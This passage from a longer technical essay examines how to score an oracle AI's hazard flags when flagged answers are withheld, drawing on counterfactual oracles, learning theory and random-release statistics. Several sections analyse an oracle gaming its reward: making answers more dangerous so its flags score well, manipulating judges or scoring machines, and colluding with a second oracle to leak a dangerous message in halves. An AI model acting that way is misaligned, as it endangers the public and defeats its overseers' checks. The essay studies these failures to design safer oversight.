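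In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect operators to repeat or rephrase questions whose answers were erased, which leaks information about the hidden answers. They also expect trouble when several organisations run counterfactual oracles. If two companies each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices, each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but that people will read the other one. The two oracles can then settle only on self-fulfilling forecasts. Similarly, erasing one oracle's hazard flag achieves little if a rival company has published the same warning from its own oracle.

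### Having a judge grade the hidden answers

An operator who refuses to release flagged answers could let a judge read them in private. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes the procedure in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. An evaluator labels a random subset of cases after the learning system has dealt with them. As long as the system can't predict the selection, the labelled cases can't differ noticeably from the others, so a system that behaves well on the labelled cases must also behave well on the rest. To check hazard flags, a panel would read a random selection of flagged answers in a secure room and rate the hazard of each numerically, and the scoring system would compare the flag with the panel's rating.

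Every selected flag can now be scored without any public release, but the flag that scores best is the one that predicts the panel's verdict. Christiano describes a learner that tries to do what its evaluator would rate highly. This isn't a problem when the rating is the goal, but a hazard verdict is a substitute for an outcome that nobody has seen.

The earlier example of 50 genetic sequences, in which only the oracle can pick out the 20 dangerous ones, shows how the substitution can fail. A panel that knows the overall proportion would rate each sequence 0.4. Under the quadratic rule, a flag of 0.4 then always gets the maximum score of 1, while a flag of 1 on a deadly sequence gets only 0.64 and a flag of 0 on a safe one gets 0.84. The oracle therefore scores highest by flagging every sequence at 0.4, ignoring what it knows about which ones are dangerous. Random selection ensures that the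 oracle will treat ungraded answers as it treats graded ones, but it doesn't correct wrong grades.

The answer might also manipulate the panel. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that the oracle's output must have no causal influence on the label used to score it, though people may study the question freely. A panel that reads the answer breaks this condition if the same oracle wrote both the answer and the flag, but not if a separate system produces the flags, because the answer is then part of that system's question and the panel never sees the flag. An automatic judge would avoid exposing people to the answer, but Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument for safety assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scoring system either. A program that has to assess free text is more exposed to manipulation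 than one that subtracts two numbers.

The panel might judge better after a debate, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge and the more convincing one earns the reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) presents debate as a way to score advice when waiting for the result would take too long or following bad advice would do too much harm, such as advice on how to have a healthy climate in 100 years. The paper acknowledges that the winning answer may still be wrong. Two debating systems might well explain to the panel how a deadly sequence differs from a harmless one, but the panel's judgment of the hazard would remain untested.

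### Computing the release inside a model

A causal model might let us calculate the missing outcome. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* represents the counterfactual oracle as a "twin network", a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the oracle's answer only in the copy that represents the actual world. The reward depends only on the other, counterfactual copy, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual world.

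Scoring a hazard flag requires the same diagram with the worlds swapped. The operator withholds the answer in the actual world, people read it in the counterfactual world, and the oracle's reward depends on how much harm follows there. The diagram doesn't provide a value for that harm. The original design gets its value by occasionally making the counterfactual world real through an erasure, but doing the same here would mean releasing the answer.

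*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that needs no real erasures. The oracle learns a model of the world from its observations, then uses an edited version, the "planning world", in which people always see a blank screen. It chooses the answer that best predicts events in the planning world and displays that answer in the real world.

Holtman points out that the learning system has to predict what people do after seeing a blank screen, but a blank screen never occurs naturally in its records. Random erasures would provide examples. Without them, he suggests, a more sophisticated system could use earlier occasions when people received the answer to a different question, since they learned as little about the present question as they would have from a blank screen.

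That seems a fair substitute for silence, but it's hard to think of an equivalent for a dangerous answer. Computing a hazard flag would require a planning world in which people read the flagged text, and the records contain no case of anyone reading a flagged text. A good model might use knowledge from outside the record, such as the biology of known pathogens, and its flags might be excellent, but we couldn't confirm that from the record.

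Rubi and Johannes note that training may also favour a less accurate picture of the counterfactual world that is easier to predict, because nobody outside the system can verify counterfactual outcomes. For hazard flags, the easiest worlds to predict would be ones where every flagged answer is harmful or none is.

An oracle might produce the comparison itself. Stuart Armstrong suggests in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) asking for two forecasts, one assuming an erasure and one not, and using the difference to estimate how manipulative a prediction could be. For the company that would have earned 6, the two forecasts would be 6 and 10.5. For a dangerous answer, the oracle might put the chance of an outbreak at 0.01 if nobody reads the answer and 0.71 if people do. The difference of 0.70 would be a better hazard flag than the usual kind, because it leaves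 out harms that would have happened anyway.

Erasures test only the 0.01 forecast. The operator can test the 0.71 forecast only by letting people read the answer, and training entirely on erasures never rewards an oracle for getting that forecast right.

### When the oracle writes answers to fit its flags

Of these repairs, only releasing the answer and hiding the flag scores the flag against actual harm from release. But if one oracle writes both the answer and the flag, it can raise its score by changing the answer, which is the problem erasure was meant to solve.

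If an answer has a chance *q* of causing harm, an honest flag earns 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) on average under the quadratic rule. The payment is 0.75 when *q* is 0.5, and rises to 1 as *q* approaches either 0 or 1. Suppose the oracle has drafted an answer with a 0.3 chance of harm and could revise it in two ways:

| Version of the answer | Chance of harm | Honest flag | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
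| Original draft | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Safer revision | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| More dangerous revision | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The dangerous revision gets the highest score, and the oracle flags it honestly, so an operator who compared flags with outcomes would conclude that the oracle was doing well. Under a proper scoring rule, the oracle maximizes its expected score on any given answer by reporting honestly. But its expected score is also higher when the outcome is more certain, and causing the harm is one way to make it certain. Rubi and Johannes have a grimmer version of this worry, that the most predictable worlds may be those in which all humans are dead or under the control of a malign superintelligence.

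A theorem in the first of the two Everitt papers locates the fault. Once irrelevant information has been removed from the diagram, a system can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from that variable to the reward. Hiding the flag breaks the chain from the flag to the readers. Another chain remains, from the answer to the readers to the harm to the score, and it operates in exactly the episodes in which the oracle is rewarded. Everitt and colleagues considered the original design safer because incentive and ability never occur together, but in this version they do.

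The operator can break the remaining chain by giving the two jobs to separate systems, a writer and a flagger, and using three kinds of episode:

| Episode | Who reads the answer | Who reads the flag | Who earns a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer erased | Nobody | Nobody | The writer, for accuracy |
| Flag erased | Ordinary readers | Nobody | The flagger, for predicting harm |
| Ordinary use | Ordinary readers, if the flag is low enough | The operator | Nobody |

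The writer gets no reward when people read its answers, and the flagger's forecasts affect nobody when they are scored. This removes the direct incentive to write answers that fit the flags, though the operator still has to release dangerous answers in the middle row.

The two systems might also cooperate. A writer that cared about the flagger's score could make its answers extreme so that they were easy to flag. Armstrong and O'Rourke raise a similar concern about their other design, an oracle restricted to a short list of safe answers. Two such oracles could each give a harmless half of a dangerous message, so the operator should settle one oracle's reward before running the next. With a hazard flag that takes a year to score, this would mean one question a year. (Another proposed remedy makes forecasters compete for a fixed total payment, so that they have less to gain from a more predictable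 world, but this depends on the choice of scoring rule.)

### Objections to the scoring system

The design depends on an automatic system that the oracle can't corrupt. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Wei Dai's post that the score comes from a physical machine, which is never truly independent of what the oracle does. He argued that making the machine hard to hack just repeats the problem of keeping an AI in a box, with a system inside that is "looking for ways to hurt you".

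Wei Dai replied that the risk should be much smaller if the operator keeps the output in protected memory and then compares it with an independent label using a simple distance formula. Christiano added that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small corrections, does not optimise for tampering. In his view the concern belongs under "inner alignment", the question of whether training produces a system that pursues the objective it was trained on. Wei Dai was not entirely reassured. He concluded that training would have to produce a system that minimises its error while behaving as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and asked whether the problem was still feasible to solve.

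Wei Dai's reply to Turner is more convincing for share prices than for hazard flags. An exchange publishes the share price, and a program can subtract the forecast from it. Investigators have to work out whether a death is traceable to someone who used a particular answer, probably after reading that answer. They can make mistakes, and the answer can mislead them. Wei Dai also warns that a hostile agent, such as an unfriendly government, could one day control the reward signal, and that an oracle that predicts this will produce outputs that serve the agent. Anyone who could keep deaths out of the official record could teach the oracle not to flag the answers that caused them.

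The design also needs an oracle that cares only about the current episode, a property alignment researchers call "myopia". A reward of zero would not deter an oracle that wants high scores later, since it could use today's released answer to make next year's harms easier to forecast. Researchers disagree about how easily myopia arises. Evan Hubinger argued in the same comments that training could produce far-sighted systems without rewarding far-sightedness, because such systems may be simpler or more natural. Wei Dai thought this unlikely under ordinary gradient descent, which keeps correcting any behaviour that sacrifices reward in the current episode. Christiano said most algorithms in use are known to optimise each episode's reward, at least roughly. Rubi and Johannes consider myopia a plausible default, but do not know how to make it more likely.

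Even if all this works, learning will be slow. Rubi and Johannes describe training through erasures as expensive and time-consuming, even for questions whose answers arrive on their own. With *e* at 0.05 and a one-year wait, a thousand answers produce about five outcomes for flagged answers, each arriving a year later. An oracle that keeps learning can eventually adjust to new kinds of question, but Wei Dai warns that it may perform very badly in the meantime. The operator could speed up learning by raising *e*, but this would release more of the answers that the oracle rates as most dangerous.

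## How much does releasing a random share of flagged answers reveal?

Releasing 5% of flagged answers at random gives the operator about five outcomes for every hundred flags. Five outcomes are enough to tell an excellent oracle from a worthless one, but most other questions take dozens or hundreds of releases. To isolate the effect of sample size, we assume for now that any harm shows promptly and that investigators can trace it to the answer, and we leave aside the damage a harmful release could do.

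### Drawing and weighting

The operator has to settle the procedure before the oracle produces any answers:

1. For each level of flag, the operator fixes a release probability *e* above zero.
2. Once the oracle has written an answer and its flag, a random draw decides whether to release the answer.
3. The operator logs the flag, the release probability and the result of the draw before anyone reads the answer.
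4. If the draw releases the answer, the operator records whether harm H follows within time T.
5. The operator counts each observed harm as 1/*e* harms and adds them up.

If *e* is 0.05, one harmful release counts as 20. This is *inverse-probability weighting*, the correction that failed on ordinary records because some cases had no chance of being observed. It works here because the operator chose all the probabilities and kept them above zero.

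The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Let *x* be the number of flagged answers whose release would cause harm. Each of these adds 1/*e* to the total with probability *e*, and 0 otherwise, so its average contribution is *e* × 1/*e* = 1. A harmless answer always adds 0. The average total is therefore *x*. The proof doesn't depend on why the oracle flagged an answer, so hidden information doesn't bias the estimate, although it made the predictions from released answers unreliable.

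Any single estimate may still be far off. The average square of a harmful answer's contribution is *e* × 1/*e*² = 1/*e*, so its variance is 1/*e* − 1. With *x* harmful answers and a separate draw for each, the variance of the total is

*x*(1/*e* − 1).

Suppose 40 of the 100 flagged answers are harmful:

| Release probability | Answers released, on average | Each harm counts as | Standard deviation of the estimate |
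|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 6 |
| 20% | 20 | 5 | 13 |
| 5% | 5 | 20 | 28 |
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 63 |

In the bottom row, the operator sees no harm about two times in three and estimates that none of the flagged answers is harmful. The rest of the time, the estimate is 100 or more. The estimates average 40, but no single estimate is close enough to 40 to be useful.

If every flagged answer has the same release probability, the operator can get a better estimate than the plain weighted total by dividing the number of harms by the number of answers released. If all 100 flagged answers were harmful, this would give 100% every time, while the weighted total would vary by about 44 either way because the draw might release three answers or seven.

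The weights matter most when the release probability varies. An operator might well release mild flags more often than severe ones. Suppose the oracle flags 1,000 answers at three levels:

| Flag | Answers | Release probability | Released | Harms seen | Each counts as | Estimated harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 20% | 120 | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 10% | 30 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
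| 0.9 | 100 | 5% | 5 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| **All** | 1,000 | | 155 | 28 | | 260 |

Of the 155 released answers, 28 (18%) were harmful. The weighted estimate for all flagged answers is 26%. The unweighted figure is too low because most of the released answers had mild flags.

The operator can also use the table to check each flag level separately. The flags of 0.1 and 0.4 look accurate, since harm followed 10% and 40% of those releases. At 0.9 the operator has only five outcomes, and four harms in five are compatible with any true rate from about 28% to 99%. Those four harms also account for more than half of the variance in the estimate of 260. The operator learns least about the most severe flags because it releases those answers least often.

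An operator who vetoes some of the draws will bias the estimate. Suppose someone reads each answer selected for release and blocks any that look too frightening. The real release probability of a blocked answer was zero, although the log lists it as 5%. If the vetoes would block half of the 40 harmful answers, the estimate will average 20. An operator who would never release answers about pathogens should exclude the topic in advance and accept that the spot check won't cover it.

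The operator can use the same log to evaluate a different flagging system, even one built later. For each released answer, the operator checks whether the new system would have been wrong and weights any error by 1/*e*, where *e* is the answer's release probability (1 for answers the oracle cleared). In the earlier comparison with a rival system, only three missing outcomes mattered. With a 5% release probability, the chance of seeing any of them is 14%.

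### How many releases are enough?

The superb oracle is right in 90 of every 100 flags, and the worthless one in only 1. Their records were identical when no flagged answers were released, but releasing five nearly always separates them. There is a 99% chance that at least three of the five cause harm if the oracle is superb, and a 95% chance that none do if it is worthless.

Most real oracles would fall somewhere between. If the operator releases five flagged answers and none does harm, the operator can rule out only harm rates above about 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. This is because the chance of five harmless releases is (1 − *r*)⁵, where *r* is the true harm rate, and it stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 45%. Suppose the oracle's flags are right 30% of the time. At the earlier threshold of 0.05, withholding those answers is clearly worthwhile, yet all five releases would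 be harmless one time in six.

The same formula gives the number of harmless releases needed to rule out lower rates. When there are many releases, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of releases.

| What the operator wants to show | Releases needed | Flagged answers needed at 5% | Total answers if the oracle flags one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below 5% | 59, all harmless | 1,180 | 11,800 |
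| The harm rate is below 1% | 299, all harmless | 5,980 | 59,800 |
| The harm rate to within 10 points, if it is really 50% | 97 | 1,940 | 19,400 |

The last row comes from the usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of releases. Halving the margin requires four times as many releases.

The requirement of 299 harmless releases is hard to meet even if the true rate of harm is below 1%. If the rate were just under 1%, a run that long would occur only about one time in twenty. The operator has a good chance of seeing one only if the rate is much lower. At 0.1%, for example, the chance is 74%. If one release causes harm, the operator needs 473 releases in total, with no other harm, to support the same claim.

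The operator can more easily settle whether answers flagged at 0.10 are harmful one time in ten or one time in a hundred. If 29 answers were released and all were harmless, that would rule out a rate of one in ten. If the true rate is one in a hundred, there is a 75% chance that all 29 will be harmless.

These figures describe a class of answers, such as everything the oracle flagged at 0.7 during one year. They don't show what a particular withheld answer would have done. If 70% of the released answers in that class cause harm, the flags are well calibrated, but any answer still in storage could belong to the other 30%. The operator could find out only by releasing it. The estimate also applies only to the period of the draws, so a retrained oracle or a new kind of question needs a new spot check.

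### Payments that a fraud model would block

Payment companies have the same gap in their records, because they never learn whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a conference talk about fraud detection at Stripe, Manapat explains that adding randomness to the live system lets a company evaluate its current model correctly and gives it unbiased data for training the next one.

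Stripe's fraud figures show why this is worth doing. In *How we built it*, an account of its fraud-detection system, Stripe says that about 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent and that it wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. Among a million payments, 1,000 would be fraudulent and about 999 legitimate ones would be blocked by mistake. If the system caught 800 of the frauds (an invented figure), more than half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate, despite the low false-alarm rate.

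A company could check this by letting through a random 5% of the payments its model would block. In the example, that is about 90 of 1,799 payments, of which about 50 would be legitimate. This sample would estimate the share of blocks that are wrongful to within about 10 percentage points. A company that handles a million payments a day could repeat the check daily. An operator whose oracle flags 100 of every 1,000 answers would need 18,000 answers to get 90 outcomes at the same release rate.

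A lender can do something similar by approving a few applicants whom its model would reject. If the model rejects 10,000 people and the lender approves a random 2% of them anyway, it gets 200 extra repayment records. If 30 of those borrowers default, the estimated default rate among rejected applicants is 15%, give or take 5 percentage points.

Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, describe a company that learns whether a transaction is fraudulent by investigating it. An oracle's operator doesn't have this option for an unreleased answer, because any harm the answer could cause hasn't happened and so can't be investigated.

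### Learning from random releases

Random releases can also correct a flagging system as it learns. In the earlier retraining example, every answer was safe, but a model trained on outcomes only for familiar answers came to give unfamiliar ones a 95% chance of being hazardous. Releasing 5% of the unfamiliar answers supplies the missing outcomes, but the model still has to weight them. Familiar answers make up only a tenth of all answers, yet without weights they would outnumber unfamiliar ones in the training data by about two to one. The model would then settle on a hazard estimate of 69% and keep withholding unfamiliar answers. Counting each outcome from the random releases 20 times makes the training data match the full population on average, and the model learns to release everything.

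Computer scientists study this kind of learning as "apple tasting". Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, define it as a series of trials in which a learner accepts or rejects each item and gets feedback only on the items it accepts. The name comes from a toy problem in which someone sorts apples by their appearance and can discover whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. The translation to hazard flags is direct:

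| Apple tasting | Hazard flags |
|---|---|
| Tasting an apple | Releasing an answer |
| Discarding an apple untasted | Withholding an answer |
| Discarding a good apple | Withholding a harmless answer |
| Tasting a rotten apple | Releasing a harmful answer |

A fuller version of the work, *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000), contains a method for adapting almost any learning algorithm to this kind of feedback. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the method and prove that it works. It starts with a flagger designed for a world in which every outcome is visible. In that world, the flagger would raise at most *F* false alarms and miss at most *K* harmful answers before it had learned the correct rule. With *N* answers to judge, the method goes as follows:

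1. Ask the flagger about the next answer.
2. If the flagger clears it, release it.
3. If the flagger flags it, release it anyway with probability *e* = √(*F*/*N*).
4. If the answer was released, show the flagger the outcome. If not, the flagger carries on as though the answer had never come up.

The average number of mistakes is then at most

*K* + 2√(*NF*).

The flagger mistakenly clears at most *K* harmful answers. On average, the random draws release at most *eN* = √(*NF*) flagged answers, all of which could be harmful.

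The remaining mistakes are harmless answers that stay withheld. On average, 1/*e* − 1 of these occur before a draw releases a harmless answer, which corrects the flagger. The flagger needs at most *F* such corrections, so on average at most *F*(1/*e* − 1) harmless answers stay withheld, which is less than √(*NF*).

Suppose *F* and *K* are both 10. For 1,000 answers, the release probability is 10% and the limit is 210 mistakes, or 21% of the answers. For a million answers, the release probability falls to 0.3% and the limit is about 6,300 mistakes, or 0.6%. The share of mistakes shrinks, but the number of flagged answers released at random can rise from 100 to nearly 3,200. The formula counts a harmful release as no worse than a false alarm. If a harmful release were 20 times as bad, the best release probability for 1,000 answers would be about 2%.

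An operator may not know *F* in advance. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) uses a version by the same inventors that adjusts the tasting probability as it runs. It tastes a rejected apple with probability √((*m* + 1)/*t*), where *m* is the number of mistakes so far and *t* is the number of apples tasted. After 100 tastings without a mistake, the probability is 10%. If 8 of the 100 had exposed mistakes, it would be 30%. After 10,000 tastings without a mistake, it is 1%.

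Brantley and colleagues applied random tasting to labelling words in text, where a cheap rule supplies labels and a human expert is expensive. Their system predicts when the two would disagree and consults the expert in those cases. If it consulted the expert only then, it would never discover a disagreement it had failed to predict, so random tasting makes it occasionally consult the expert on other words too. Because some labels are far more common than others, they ran a separate tasting schedule for each label. An operator could do the same for topics, so that a thousand harmless releases about cookery wouldn't reduce the checking of flags about chemistry.

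There is a trade-off behind all these schedules, and *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) isolates it in a problem with just two actions. One reveals the losses from both actions and the other reveals nothing. A learner that rests on the uninformative action and starts a trial of the other with probability *e* per round does worse than the better action by an amount of order

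1/*e* + *eN*.

The term *eN* is the loss from the trials, and 1/*e* is the loss from rounds in which the learner misses its chance to start a trial that would have kept producing gains. Ignoring constant factors, the total loss over 10,000 rounds is 520 if *e* is 5%, 200 if *e* is 1%, and 1,010 if *e* is 0.1%. The best value of *e* is about 1/√*N*. If the informative action no longer revealed how the two compare, the loss would grow in proportion to *N*, as it can for an operator who never releases a flagged answer.

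### What kinds of hazard can a flagger learn?

The guarantee for random tasting depends on the underlying flagger. If *F* is very large, so is the limit on mistakes. Raman and colleagues worked out how the number of mistakes depends on the set of rules that might separate harmful answers from harmless ones. They first assume that one rule in the set is correct about every answer, which leaves only three possibilities.

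The number of mistakes may stop growing. Suppose there are unlimited kinds of answers and exactly one kind is harmful. The flagger can release everything until an answer causes harm, then always withhold that kind, so it makes only one mistake. Any finite set of rules also belongs to this easiest group. The flagger releases every answer that at least one surviving rule classifies as harmless, so all its mistakes are harmful releases, and it may make a great many before only the correct rule is left.

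If the example is reversed so that exactly one kind of answer is harmless, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to √*N*. A flagger that saw every outcome would again need only one mistake, but one that sees only released answers has to find the harmless kind by releasing answers that are probably harmful. Raman and colleagues give a rule that doesn't use randomness. The flagger withholds each kind of answer until it has come up √*N* times, then releases it once. With 10,000 answers, at most 100 kinds can come up 100 times each, so there are at most 100 harmful releases. The flagger also withholds the harmless kind at most 100 times. With one further possible mistake, the total is at most 201. No method can guarantee an average of fewer than √*N*/8 mistakes, or about 13 in this case.

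In the remaining case, the rules are so varied that a flagger never learns enough from past answers, and mistakes grow in proportion to *N*. Whether this happens depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary, choosing the answers one by one, could force on the best non-random flagger that sees every outcome. If this number is finite, the flagger can learn, and the share of answers it gets wrong shrinks towards zero.

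Chase and Mehalel (2024) proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that whenever some rule in the set is perfect, a flagger that can learn with random releases can also learn without them. Their method makes on the order of √(*dN* log *N*) mistakes, where *d* is the set's Littlestone dimension. This settles a question that Raman and colleagues had left open. An operator still has good reason to release flagged answers at random. A fixed schedule gives each one a release probability of 0 or 1, so the operator can't estimate the harm rate among withheld answers by weighting the released ones. An oracle that knew the schedule could also work out which of its flags the operator would test.

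Harm from an answer is partly a matter of luck. No rule will predict every outcome, so the fair comparison is with the best rule in the set. Raman and colleagues show that the smallest number of extra mistakes that any method can guarantee lies between

√(*dN*/8) and 3√(*dN* ln *N*).

If *d* is 10 and there are a million answers, the limits are about 1,100 and 35,000, or 0.1% and 3.5% of the total. The lower limit applies even to a flagger that sees every outcome. Missing outcomes therefore matter much less here than in the example with one harmless kind, where they increased the number of mistakes from one to a number that grows with √*N*.

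The algorithm behind the upper limit gives every candidate rule a weighted vote and releases each answer with a probability based on the votes. It reduces the weight of rules that turn out to be wrong and, as in a spot check, divides each observed error by the release probability. That probability never falls below a floor, which is 1.5% for 100 candidate rules and 10,000 answers. With those numbers, the algorithm makes on average at most 644 more mistakes than the best rule, so the flags will still be poor if the best rule is poor.

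Other methods concentrate releases on the answers whose flags are least certain. Grant and Leslie assume that the chance of each outcome depends on an item's features through a logistic curve, and use Thompson sampling. Before each decision, the learner randomly picks one version of the curve that fits the evidence so far, giving likelier versions a greater chance, and acts as if it were true. An answer whose hazard is in doubt will look safe under some versions and dangerous under others, so the learner releases it fairly often. It rarely releases an answer when every plausible version supports the flag. With *k* features, the extra loss is of order √(*kN* log *N*), and an approximate form of the method did better than existing methods in their simulations. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, adds two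 algorithms for similar problems and tests them on balancing the cost of running language models against the accuracy of their responses.

In all these results, someone else decides the order in which the answers arrive. An operator with a store of withheld answers can choose which to release next, which may help a great deal. Suppose an answer is harmful if it exceeds some unknown level of detail. An adversary could keep presenting answers between the most detailed one known to be safe and the least detailed one known to be harmful, forcing mistakes indefinitely. But an operator who releases the stored answers from least to most detailed will find the limit after one harmful release.

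Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) study this version of the problem in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*. When the learner chooses the order and some rule is perfect, the number of mistakes either stays constant, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of answers, grows roughly as its square root, or grows in proportion to it. The learner succeeds whenever the rules have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of answers they can divide into harmful and harmless in every possible way. This requirement is weaker than a finite Littlestone dimension, and the rules about detail meet it. The outcomes of answers the operator picks this way can improve the flagger, but they can't replace the random draws in estimating how many of the stored answers are harmful, because the picked answers are not a random sample.

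## When is random release too dangerous, and can a restricted trial replace it?

Releasing five of a hundred flagged answers is usually enough to tell an excellent oracle from a useless one. But if 20 of the hundred are hazardous, those five releases cause one harm on average, with about a two-in-three chance of at least one.

Whether this is worth doing depends on how bad the harm is. Let one unit be the usefulness of a typical answer, and suppose, as before, that one harm outweighs 20 units. The five releases then do 20 units of harm on average and provide 5 units of usefulness, for a net loss of 15. But the operator may discover that the flags are worthless. If only 1 flagged answer in 100 were harmful, releasing each later hundred would gain 80 units, so a loss of 15 is small by comparison.

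If each harm does a million units of damage, the same five releases do a million units of damage on average. That is more than the operator could ever gain by releasing a few harmless answers.

### Cutting the release probability to fit the loss

The operator can reduce the risk by releasing the answers that seem most dangerous less often. If the operator accepts an expected loss of at most one unit for each flagged answer, an answer that could cause a loss of *L* units can have a release probability of at most 1/*L*.

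| Feared loss, in units | Highest release probability | Flagged answers needed for one release, on average | Flagged answers needed for 59 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 20 | 1,180 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 59,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 59,000,000 |

The last column uses the 59 harmless releases needed to show a harm rate below 5%. An operator whose oracle flagged 100 answers a day in the worst category would need about 1,600 years to collect them. Even then, the result would be nearly useless, because with a million units at stake, withholding is right whenever the chance of harm exceeds one in a million. Showing that the rate is below that threshold takes about three million harmless releases.

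The cap also limits only the average loss. About once in a million draws, the operator releases an answer that may cause the full loss of a million units. Someone who prefers many small losses to one enormous loss would have to reduce the release probability faster than 1/*L* as *L* grows, and would learn even less.

If the operator takes the estimate of *L* from the oracle, the oracle can avoid nearly all checking by exaggerating *L*.

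### Losses without a limit

Sometimes nobody can put an upper limit on the loss. An operator who insists that the worst case stay within the cap then can't choose any positive release probability, because for each one, some possible loss is large enough to exceed the cap.

An operator who cares only about average losses may be able to accept random release even when losses have no upper limit, because their average can still be finite. Suppose a release causes a loss of 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the average, so the average is infinite. If the probabilities were instead 3/4, 3/16, 3/64, and so on, the average would be 3 units. The operator has to know how quickly the chances of larger disasters shrink, and can't learn this from a handful of releases.

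*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner in this position. In each round, the learner can act or abstain. If it acts, it can gain at most 1 unit but lose any amount. Abstaining earns nothing and reveals nothing about what acting would have earned. Similar situations have similar rewards, and acting is worthwhile in the most familiar situation.

In Liaw and Plaut's worst case, acting in a situation at distance *D* from the familiar one earns 1 − *cD*, where *c* is a constant. If *D* has an infinite average, the expected loss from acting once without looking at the situation is also infinite. They note that the proof also covers a learner that takes its first action with a fixed probability. So cutting a spot check's release probability from 5% to one in a billion doesn't help, because one billionth of an infinite expected loss is still infinite.

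They also prove that in some cases no method can guarantee a result close to the best possible. Suppose the learner faces 1,000 situations, all at distance 1,000, and *c* is 1. Each time the learner acts, it gains 1 unit in one possible world and loses 999 in another. A learner that always abstains gets the same record in both worlds, just as an operator who withholds every flagged answer does. If the two worlds are equally likely, abstaining throughout falls 500 units short of the best possible result on average, and acting even once falls at least 499.5 short.

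Liaw and Plaut propose that the learner act only within a trusted distance of the familiar situation, and stop wherever the evidence already shows harm. An operator could similarly start from answers that had proved safe and gradually release less similar ones. But the guarantee weakens very quickly as the number of relevant features grows. It also depends on similar cases having similar risks, which is a safer assumption for loan applicants than for answers.

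Asking someone who already knows whether an action is safe would avoid the experiment. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives a guarantee that the total chance of catastrophe goes to zero, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to a learner that also has to earn rewards. The learner mostly follows a default method and consults a mentor in unfamiliar situations, whose share of all decisions shrinks toward zero. A surgical robot might have such a mentor. For a flagged answer, the mentor would have to know what releasing it would do, and an operator with access to such a person would hardly need the oracle's flags.

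### Harm that never reaches the log

Many of the hazards an oracle might flag don't fit the assumption we have made so far, that any harm appears promptly and investigators can trace it to the answer.

Suppose 40% of the released answers in some class eventually cause harm. Half of those harms arrive before the operator scores the flags, and investigators connect half of the early ones to the answer. The log then shows harm from

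0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%

of releases. Flags of 0.4 were exactly right, but they look four times too high. An oracle retrained on this log would learn to report 0.1.

Releasing more answers doesn't correct the error. Fifty-nine releases with no logged harm normally rule out harm rates above 5%, but if only a quarter of harms are logged, the same result rules out only rates above about 20%. The operator could wait ten years instead of one to catch more of the slow harms, but would probably have replaced the oracle by then.

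Tracing harm requires seeing how people use what they receive. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered that someone had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic oversees the system Claude runs on, which helped it discover this. A developer can see much less of how an open-weight model is used, because people can run it on their own hardware. A released answer is more like an open-weight model, since the operator may know who first read it but not who received a copy.

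Released knowledge also changes the hazard of later answers. Suppose two answers each contain half of a dangerous method, and neither half does any harm alone. If each has a 5% chance of release, both get out only once in 400 times, so the spot check will almost always find them harmless. If the operator then releases the whole class, both halves go out together. A release can also make a later answer less dangerous. Once a recipe is public, a second answer containing it may add no danger, so flagging that answer would now be a false alarm. The operator can't reverse either change by withdrawing an answer, because its readers still know what it contained.

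### What a restricted trial can measure

A restricted trial is meant to provide some of the missing information without letting everyone read the answer. For a flagged answer to cause deliberate harm, somebody has to try to misuse it, the attempt has to work, and the result has to get past existing defences and hurt people. Each kind of trial measures only part of this sequence.

| Trial | What it measures | What it leaves out |
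|---|---|---|
| Sealed laboratory | Whether people can carry out the instructions | Whether anyone would try, and what would follow outside |
| Simulated target | Whether an attack works on a copy or model of the real system | Attackers' motives, real defenders and real damage |
| Vetted readers | What approved people do with the answer in the real world | What everyone else would do |
| Release after the danger has passed | Whether the answer was accurate, and what it does now | What it would have done earlier |

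Restricted trials are better at exposing false alarms than at confirming hazards. If skilled technicians follow a flagged recipe exactly and it produces nothing, the recipe as written can't cause an outbreak, although a reader might be able to fix it. If the recipe works, the operator still doesn't know whether anyone would use it.

A public answer can also be dangerous when each attempt to use it is unlikely to succeed, because many readers may try it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

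### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

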